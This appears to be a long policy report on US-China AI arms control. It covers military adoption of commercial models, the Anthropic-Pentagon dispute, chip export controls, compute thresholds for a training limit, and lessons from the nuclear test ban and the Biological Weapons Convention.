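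The hotline agreement is weak evidence for the claim, sometimes made by supporters of confidence-building measures, that such measures lead to real limits. Six weeks after it, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, but the hotline probably did not produce the treaty. The three governments had been negotiating about tests for years, and the fear that followed the missile crisis gave them a reason to conclude both agreements. Washington and Beijing have not yet had a comparable scare over AI.

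### Whether the 2026 measures matter

One argument for the measures, which Kelly and colleagues make in their title, is that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Officials who have met several times know whom to call and what the other side means by a term such as "incident", and they cannot learn this in the middle of an emergency. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) made a similar point about the Washington summit, which produced no major breakthroughs but set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

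The planned exchange on testing could also help prepare for a later limit on advanced AI. Any such limit would need agreed methods for measuring what a model can do or how much computing it took to train. American and Chinese specialists could develop part of those methods by comparing their tests, without committing their governments to anything. The measures come from a president who opposes global AI rules, but a later administration with a different view would at least inherit a forum in which to raise the subject.

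A skeptic could argue that both governments have carried on as before. The United States tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and its Treasury secretary considers winning the AI race more important than anything else. China has not changed its position on military AI. No public text obliges either side to send an alert, so a government could stay silent about an embarrassing accident without breaking any promise. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the difficult questions that the Washington summit left unresolved.

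The skeptics are right about the measures as they stand, but they ask too much of this kind of agreement, because a hotline can prevent a war without slowing anyone's research. A fairer objection is that the hotline was mainly an announcement in its first two months. It will become a real confidence-building measure if the two governments name duty officers, agree on a short list of events to report and run an exercise in which one side sends a practice alert. The SI Dialogue needs less, since it will have some value as long as specialists attend and it keeps meeting after the next dispute over Taiwan.

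Neither would tell one government much about the other's military models. Bessent spoke of testing advanced models "before their release", which suits a company about to sell a product. An armed force that trains a model on classified computers for its own analysts never releases it to the public. Unless the two governments agree to include such models, their specialists could discuss safety tests for years without mentioning them, and an armed force would probably be especially reluctant to report that its model had gone wrong.

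## 2023 to 2026: the defense programs a training limit would have to cover

While American and Chinese diplomats negotiated over military AI, both countries' militaries were adopting large language models trained by companies. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. PLA units sought tools built on models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer. There is no public evidence that either military has trained a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. A training limit that covered only companies would therefore slow both militaries at first, but either could escape it by training models itself.

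### The prohibited uses of October 2024

Biden acknowledged in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the recent shift in AI had occurred "mostly outside of Government". He wanted defense and intelligence agencies to catch up, with safeguards. When planning computing facilities, the agencies were to consider large-scale AI and, where appropriate, build sites that could handle frontier models for research and intelligence analysis.

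The safeguards came in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which prohibited nine uses of AI. Six concerned civil liberties: profiling people for exercising their rights, suppressing free speech or access to a lawyer, unlawful discrimination, inferring emotions, inferring traits such as religion from biometric data, and making final decisions on immigration status. The other three were closer to military operations:

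- Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates.
- They could not circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader.
- They could not remove people from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

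The nuclear rule repeated the Western promise of 2022. The framework left the regulation of autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. It allowed some other dangerous uses, such as self-spreading malware, but required agencies to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators.

The framework covered systems that agencies developed or bought. It required agencies to examine the quality of training data but did not limit model size.

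### What survives of it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Biden's memorandum and its "associated guidance" on June 5, 2026. The nine prohibitions no longer apply as a list, but other rules still cover part of what they prohibited. The Constitution and statutes forbid much of what the first three described. Trump's new memorandum also bars national security agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. Congress had declared in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons.

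The rules on casualty estimates and on labeling intelligence reports have no public replacement. The framework's order that the armed forces follow the 2023 Political Declaration lapsed with it. The White House asked for a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, so similar rules may exist in secret.

The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, instead sees the administration becoming more cautious after first giving technology companies a fairly free hand. His reading fits the models that companies release, which an executive order addressed three days earlier, but the memorandum mostly removes restrictions on the military's own use of AI.

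### The "any lawful use" standard

In a strategy dated January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its staff to move faster and set out to become an "AI-first" force. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote in it that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend.

The strategy starts seven projects, each with a single leader and monthly progress reports. One uses AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. A third, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models at all classification levels. The department had launched it in December 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in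 Strategy Document*.

The department wants to deploy AI companies' latest models within 30 days of their public release and will make this a main criterion when it buys them. It also wants models free of usage policies that limit lawful military applications. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until early July, to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Under that clause, a company cannot forbid a use that the law permits. No US law prohibits autonomous weapons, so a developer that signs the clause could not keep its model out of them. Directive 3000.09 would still require senior review. But the directive is only department policy, and the strategy also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not found in statute. Hegseth did not say whether the board could waive the directive.

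### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models in military operations since 2024, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The March 2026 *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* records that the company considered Claude not ready to be used safely for either purpose.

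On February 27 and March 3, 2026, after months of failed negotiations, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even nonmilitary business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. It also required Anthropic to keep providing the model for up to six months, and the company raised this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

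Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

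On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own procurement, but the wider ban remains blocked.

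The Pentagon's argument about authority is reasonable, since an elected government is accountable for its wars and a commander needs to know that a tool will work when a mission begins. But this is a much better reason to buy from another supplier than to punish contractors for unrelated business with Anthropic.

The White House's June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade a model that forces depend on, or materially alter it without government approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they may grant waivers of up to a year. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos and that the memorandum allowed a waiver for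 it.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was entirely about use. Neither side proposed limiting what Anthropic could train, and the Pentagon complained that it could not make full use of a very capable model.

### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

In January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) described plans to put xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. To install such a model, engineers copy its parameters onto computers that the government has approved for secret data. The company has already trained the model on its ordinary commercial chips, so the classified computers only have to run it and perhaps train it further on secret documents.

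The company trains the model in its data center before the model goes onto the classified network. An inspector could therefore verify how much computing went into the model by visiting the data center, without seeing that network.

### Military-civil fusion and the PLA's suppliers

China's leaders made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 they set up a commission under Xi to direct it. The policy aims to share technology, staff and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy also proposes to draw on "hundreds of billions" in private investment, though American officials often treat military-civil fusion as uniquely Chinese. The countries differ mainly in what a company can refuse. A Chinese developer seems very unlikely to turn down the PLA publicly and then sue the defense ministry.

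The PLA publishes many of its tenders and contract awards, and researchers have used them to identify its suppliers. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). State-owned defense companies and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but many of the others were young private firms.

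DeepSeek appeared often in these records after it released its R1 model in January 2025. That June, an American official told Reuters that procurement records of the PLA and related bodies mentioned the company more than 150 times, a count Reuters could not verify. In October, Reuters reported finding about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It also described an autonomous support vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that used DeepSeek's technology, and university researchers who said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds.

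PLA researchers have used American models too. In 2024, scientists linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science published a paper on ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool they had built on Meta's openly available Llama model. Meta's license prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to stop people in China from downloading the model.

These records show much less about what the PLA has in service. A tender describes what a unit wants to buy, and the supplier may never deliver it or may deliver something that works badly. Some mentions of DeepSeek are probably marketing, since every Chinese software company had a reason to use the name in 2025. The mentions also do not prove that DeepSeek cooperated, because anyone can download its models. The American official who counted 150 mentions worked for a government that wanted to justify controls on chips.

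The PLA could still be training a large model of its own, since a secret project would be the least likely to appear in public tenders. The tenders are better evidence that ordinary units prefer to start from existing models.

### Training a model or adapting one

In the United States, too, agencies should adapt commercial or open-source AI under the June 2026 memorandum, but they may develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. In setting its target of 30 days after public release, the Pentagon assumes that companies will train the best models and that the military will receive them.

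Adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training a new one. If a military further trains a trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens of classified reports, the usual estimate is 6 × 10^12 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^21 operations. That is 1/20,000 of the 1.2 × 10^26 operations needed to train the model on twenty trillion tokens. Counted by itself, the extra training would fall below the 10^22 operations at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts to require inspectors' approval.

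Adapting a model through reinforcement learning can take much more compute. If the same trillion-parameter model wrote ten million operational plans of 20,000 tokens each and learned from scores in a simulator, it would process 2 × 10^11 tokens. Producing each token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about six more, so the total would be about 8 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^11 = 1.6 × 10^24 operations. That would exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 but is only 1.6% of 10^26.

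The Pentagon leaves the main training to companies because it lacks the staff, the experience of many earlier runs and enough chips in one place. Building these up would take years, so buying a finished model is easier. The Pentagon could afford the training itself. At an assumed rent of two dollars an hour for an H100 chip running at half its peak speed, 10^26 operations would cost about $110 million, which any one of the four contracts of 2025 could have paid for. Even a run ten times larger would cost less than many weapons programs.

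### Whether a limit on companies would bind the armed forces

If both militaries depend on companies for their best models, a limit on what companies can train also limits what the militaries can get. If Washington and Beijing barred companies from training models with more than 10^26 operations and did not mention defense programs, the Pentagon could keep using its existing models but would get no larger ones. For the first year or two, such a limit would slow military AI almost as much as one that explicitly covered the armed forces.

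A defense contract would be the quickest way to avoid a training limit, so the treaty would need to cover anyone who trains AI on a government's behalf. Civilian and military training would be especially hard to distinguish in China, where a state-owned arms maker, a military university and a private developer may work on the same project.

The armed forces could also begin to train models themselves. They have little reason to today because companies do it better, but a limit on companies would give them a reason. The June 2026 memorandum orders a plan for secure AI computing facilities, which could support training as well as daily use. If the agreement exempted such a site, the government would not need to hide it, but a rival that saw the building and power lines by satellite would still have to guess what was inside.

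The level of the cap matters too. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, on which R1 is based, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A limit of 10^26, about thirty times higher, would not have affected the PLA's supply of such models, while the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 would have forbidden V3.

A training limit that applied only to companies would thus also constrain defense programs for as long as they remained customers. Because the programs rely on companies, a joint limit would have military effects from the first day, which gives both defense ministries a reason to oppose it.

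### How domestic rules treat military work

American rules have long separated national security systems from other government computers. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) explains that the term covers systems that involve intelligence, cryptology, command of military forces or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. Under Biden, civilian agencies followed a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, while national security systems followed the framework with the nine prohibitions.

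The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns frontier models that companies plan to release. It provides for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The NSA director decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their abilities in cyber operations. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

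The order does not provide equivalent testing for models that the government trains. If the NSA built a model with the same abilities as the companies' models, the order would give nobody outside the national security agencies a right to test it. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so a defense agency judges the companies' models under an order that does not cover its own.

The voluntary part also has limits. Later in June, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result "de facto licensing". The administration has thus shown that it can restrain a company's finished model within days, but it has not used that power to limit training or to restrain models that its own agencies use.

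China's rules leave out the military less visibly. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering such services. The PLA does not need a special exemption, because a model for officers on a military network is not a public service. The Measures also leave out a company's internal models of any size.

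Other Chinese laws mention the armed forces by name. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law leave the protection of military networks and data to separate rules from the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA and which Xi chairs.

Neither country's rules cap the size of a training run, civilian or military. Negotiators would therefore have no civilian limit to extend to defense programs and would have to create one for both at once.

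### Chip controls, a limit imposed on the other side

The United States has openly cited military reasons for trying to limit the training of advanced AI in China. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. It argued that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons of mass destruction and other weapons, speed up military planning and decisions, and improve autonomous military systems. It also cited human rights abuses.

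The US chip export controls applied to all of China. The United States had previously blacklisted particular Chinese laboratories and supercomputing centers, but because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, it did not trust civilian buyers to keep chips from the PLA. The same reasoning would lead a cautious treaty drafter to cover both companies and armed forces, though American officials have not applied it to American companies.

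The controls have only partly limited training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to stay within the 2022 thresholds and could sell it to China until the Commerce Department tightened those thresholds a year later. Chinese developers also rented computing power from data centers abroad, so they didn't have to import the chips. A rule addressing this practice took effect on November 19, 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

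The new rule is closer to a training limit than the earlier ones because it concerns who uses the computing as well as where the chips are. Enforcing it requires data centers to know who their customers are and how much computing they use. Enforcing a treaty on training would require much of the same information, but about American customers too.

China has objected to the US export controls from the beginning. In October 2022 its foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing them to preserve its technological dominance, and in December China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO. Chinese officials argue that security is a pretext for holding back a competitor.

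The charge that the military concern is a pretext is partly fair. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. A government that thought each chip strengthened the PLA would have little reason to allow the sales in return for a share of the revenue. But the military concern is also real, since the PLA's tenders show that it wants the kind of models these chips train.

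In October 2025 China also announced export controls on rare earths, metals needed for electronics and many weapons. Under these rules it would generally refuse licenses for foreign military users and review case by case any exports for AI research with potential military uses. It suspended the rules a few weeks later as part of a trade truce.

Export controls do not restrict the government that imposes them, so its own laboratories can train models of any size and its military can use them. The controls also give the other side a reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make both the controls and a treaty based on counting chips harder to enforce. For Beijing, an agreement that froze training but left the controls in place would make an American advantage permanent. Chinese negotiators would therefore probably demand relief from the controls in any deal, and Washington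 would have to decide whether inspecting Chinese data centers, including the PLA's, mattered more than denying China chips.

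## Earlier limits on weapons development: nuclear tests and biological weapons

No agreement restricts how the United States or China may develop military AI, but both countries have accepted limits on developing other weapons. In 1996 they signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which forbids the explosions that show whether a new warhead works, but neither has ratified it. They are also parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, which forbids states to develop or keep biological weapons but has no inspectors.

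### How a test ban slows new designs

Each party to the CTBT promises not to conduct nuclear explosions, for weapon tests or any other purpose, and to stop anyone else from conducting them in places it controls, according to the treaty text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The draft treaty on AI training by Scher and colleagues contains two similar obligations. The CTBT makes no exception for armed forces, and such an exception would make little sense because only armed forces acquire new warheads.

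Much weapons work remains legal. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (National Research Council, 2012) lists activities that the State Department considers permitted, including computer modeling, laboratory fusion experiments, and tests with fissile material that never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. A state can also build more warheads of an existing design and new missiles to carry them. China has done so on a large scale, and an American official expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

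The ban makes it hard to trust a design that differs much from those a country has already tested. For example, engineers who want to halve the weight of a warhead so that one missile can carry two might use less explosive to compress the plutonium and change the shape of the parts. Their computer model, calibrated on past tests, predicts the effects of small changes well but is less accurate for large ones. If the plutonium compresses slightly less than predicted, the warhead may produce only a fraction of its intended yield. One test explosion would reveal this. Without it, the military must either deploy a warhead that might fail or keep the heavier one.

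The National Research Council concludes that under a test ban, states can confidently deploy only designs within the range of those they have tested. France prepared for this limit by using its last tests, in 1995, to validate a "robust" warhead concept that it could build later without further explosions.

The ban favors countries with a long testing record. The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests, while China conducted 45. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) argues that China would gain more from renewed testing than the United States or Russia would. China still signed the ban, though it had already completed its final series of tests.

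### Signed in 1996, still not in force

The United States was the first country to sign the CTBT and China the second. The treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) lists six that have signed without ratifying (China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States) and three that have not signed (India, North Korea and Pakistan). Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

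The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by a vote of 48 for and 51 against, well short of the required two-thirds. Opponents doubted that the United States could detect cheating or keep its own warheads reliable without tests. The concern about reliability has since become much weaker. In 2012 the National Research Council found that the technical means of maintaining the arsenal were better than it had anticipated ten years earlier. Rusten adds that the secretaries of energy and defense have certified every year since 1996 that the country does not need to resume explosive testing.

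No president has brought the test-ban treaty back for another vote, and China's legislature has not ratified it either. Testing is therefore limited only by each government's voluntary halt and by a signatory's legal duty not to act against a treaty's object and purpose. Either government could end its halt without breaking a treaty in force, but the last acknowledged American test was in 1992 and the last Chinese one in 1996.

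American support has weakened, however. In October 2025 the United States cast its first vote against the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the CTBT. It was the only country to vote against the resolution, while 168 countries, including China, voted in favor. The American delegation said that the administration was not pursuing ratification and therefore could not support calls for it.

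### What the monitoring network can detect

The CTBTO, an organization in Vienna, runs a worldwide monitoring network even though the treaty is not in force. The network has 307 certified facilities out of 337 planned. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low sound in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases.

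To identify an underground test, analysts first locate the source from the times at which seismic waves reach different stations, then compare the types of wave. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault and usually produces stronger shear waves. Seismic records cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical, but radioactive gas leaking from the site can. Inspectors could resolve a doubtful case by examining the site, but the treaty allows such inspections only after it enters into force.

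According to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It detected all six North Korean tests. A few months earlier, Floyd had said that it "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere", which is too strong given the 500-tonne threshold. Near known test sites, where analysts can compare a signal with records of past explosions, the network may detect explosions of a few tons or less.

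A government can also try to hide a test by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the most effective decoupling on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. In hard rock such as that at China's test site, the factor would be 20 to 40, so a 300-ton explosion there could look like one of 8 to 15 tons.

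The table combines the limits of detection with Liang's summary of what a designer could learn from small tests. An unboosted device has no added fusion fuel to raise its yield.

| Yield | What a designer could learn | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Barely above a self-sustaining chain reaction | Safety, some questions about computer models, some unboosted designs | Nobody can rule out such tests without access to the site |
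| Up to 100 tons | Safety, low-yield unboosted devices | Below the network's general threshold, although stations may record a signal |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Improved implosion designs, compact weapons | Reliable from about 500 tonnes, unless the tester uses decoupling |

Verification can be good enough despite these gaps, provided the violations it misses are not very important. In 2002 the National Research Council found that a country could not confidently hide a test above 1 or 2 kilotons from a fully working network, even with decoupling. It judged that Russia and China could learn something useful from smaller secret tests, but that such tests would add little to the threat the two countries already posed.

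### The American accusation and China's reply

In late October 2025, Trump wrote that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Within days, the energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, gave a different explanation at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. According to the official record of his speech, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), the president was referring to Russian and Chinese tests that violated those countries' own testing halts.

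DiNanno accused China of conducting a secret nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020, and hiding it by decoupling. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons, but he did not give the yield of the alleged 2020 explosion. His colleague Christopher Yeaw later cited a magnitude 2.75 event that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded that day.

A rough calculation shows that the American account is at least physically plausible. For explosions in hard rock, seismologists often use the formula

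magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

A magnitude of 2.75 gives a yield of about 5.4 tons. If decoupling had reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would have been about 110 to 220 tons. However, the formula comes from much larger explosions, and the calculation assumes that the event was an explosion.

The public evidence is too thin to establish that China tested a weapon, though Washington may have secret evidence. On February 17 Floyd confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said that it could not determine their cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found a pattern that could fit an explosion but noted that earthquakes can produce similar ones. It could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Satellite images were also inconclusive, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies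 Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*. The Tribune's *China shuns any nuclear commitments for itself* points out that the State Department had not listed the event in any of its yearly compliance reports through April 2025.

China denied the accusation and said that the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), Ambassador Li Song cites Floyd's first statement, that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, as proof that the charge is groundless. Floyd's statement does not prove this, because the network cannot reliably identify explosions as small as the alleged one.

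The dispute has led to some quiet diplomacy. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported confidential talks between the two governments about China's arsenal and its compliance with the test ban, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On September 30 American scientists set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve detection of decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026). Such experiments could make future accusations easier to check, but Russia has questioned similar experiments.

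In October CNN reported that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea that China had raised first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The Russian news agency Sputnik reported that American officials were willing to discuss visits to test sites, while China still refused any talks that might limit its nuclear buildup. China's foreign ministry then denied that it was discussing an exchange of visits, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. If the reports are right, China was more open in private than in public to letting Americans visit military research sites.

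### From a ban on use to a ban on development

Governments restricted the use of biological weapons before their development, and many diplomats now follow the same order for AI. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited using biological weapons in war but not making them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972, added a ban on development.

According to a U.S. Department of State history published with the text of the Biological Weapons Convention, Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1969, while the Soviet Union wanted the same treaty to cover chemical weapons. The United States sided with Britain. It argued that biological weapons presented "less intractable problems" than chemical weapons, which many countries kept to deter a chemical attack and would not give up without reliable assurance that others had done the same.

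President Richard Nixon could accept a ban even more easily, because he had already decided to give up biological weapons. In November 1969 he renounced all methods of biological warfare, whatever other countries did, and ordered the Pentagon to plan the disposal of its stocks, so when the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971, the United States could agree to it. The Senate unanimously approved the BWC, which banned development, in December 1974. At the same time it approved the Geneva Protocol, which banned use and had been adopted half a century earlier.

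China took no part in negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1972 its representative at the UN called the convention a "sham" and criticized it for leaving out chemical weapons. China joined in November 1984, and the convention had 189 parties by December 2025, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026).

### A complete ban without inspectors

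Each party to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention promises "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological weapons. The ban also covers germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other ...". It applies to them "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes techniques developed since 1972, such as modern genetic engineering.

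The test therefore depends heavily on purpose. A military laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but not tons of it to fill bombs. A scientist who studies how anthrax spreads through the air might be designing better masks or a better weapon, and most of the experiments would be the same. The convention also does not list research among the activities it forbids.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. A government that suspects a violation can consult the other government or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange some information about their activities, but nobody has the authority to check it.

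The Soviet Union exploited this from the start. Along with the United States and Britain, it was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that hid a weapons program behind ordinary pharmaceutical work. The whole program employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but the scale of the program became clear only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

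### The protocol of 2001 and the AI proposal of 2025

In 1994 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention created a group to draft a legally binding agreement to strengthen it. Six years of negotiations produced a draft protocol that would have required governments to declare certain laboratories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft on July 25, 2001. American officials said that a determined cheater could evade detection under the protocol and that inspections would endanger biodefense work and companies' trade secrets.

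These objections sound contradictory but are compatible, because an inspector in a vaccine plant might learn valuable production methods without being able to tell whether the same tanks had produced a weapon the month before. The United States also had military research it did not want others to see. That September the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to learn whether terrorists could do so. Officials called both projects defensive, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed.

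Trump returned to the subject at the General Assembly in September 2025 and said that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. Such a system could compare governments' declarations with scientific papers, equipment purchases, shipping records and satellite images, and flag laboratories whose activities do not match the declarations. It might also appeal to a government that does not want inspectors in its own laboratories. But records of a laboratory buying fermentation tanks do not show what it will grow in them. Someone would still have to visit the flagged laboratories, and the convention gives nobody the right to do so.

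More than a year later, the BWC still has no verification system, and the administration appears not to have publicly presented a working one. In November 2026, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) still discussed which threats future measures should cover, including those that AI makes possible.

### Why both governments could accept these limits

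The CTBT came 51 years after the first nuclear explosion. By then the United States had enough data to replace many tests with computer models, and China had finished its last test series two months before it signed. Both countries gave up a method of development they had already used extensively. Perry World House notes that governments want to keep flexibility while they are still adopting a new technology, and a ban on testing in 1950 would have restricted them far more.

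The BWC fits this pattern less well. The American program was already more than 25 years old, but biology was about to change enormously, and neither superpower could know what it was giving up. The United States accepted that uncertainty because it placed little value on the weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nuclear weapons were much more valuable to both countries, but the test ban let them keep all their warheads. Neither treaty took away a weapon that American or Chinese forces relied on, whereas a training limit would restrict a technology that both are still adopting and want more of.

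The treaties also differ in how easily outsiders can detect violations. A large nuclear test shakes the ground thousands of kilometers away, so each government could expect to notice a serious violation by the other. A biological weapons plant, however, can look like a vaccine factory. The United States accepted the BWC without inspections because it no longer wanted biological weapons, even if the Soviet Union cheated. The Soviet Union still wanted them and kept developing them despite the treaty.

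Even nuclear tests cannot always be verified from outside, because confirming the smallest explosions requires access to the test site. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would provide that access, but thirty years after it opened for signature it is still not in force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

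## Whether either government would accept training limits on defense programs

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on training AI models, and neither has proposed one for its own armed forces. When leading American developers called for slower progress in September 2026, Trump answered that he wanted to keep the American lead, and a Chinese spokesperson warned against fear-mongering. However, governments have refused weak agreements on other weapons and later accepted strong ones, so votes and signatures on military AI are weaker evidence than they appear of what either government would accept.

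### The commitments compared

The table compares the main texts by what they restrict, whether they are legally binding, whether they apply to defense programs and whether outsiders could check compliance.

| Text | What it restricts | Legally binding | Defense programs | Outside checks | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Call to Action (February 2023) | Nothing specific | No | Covered | None | Endorsed | Endorsed |
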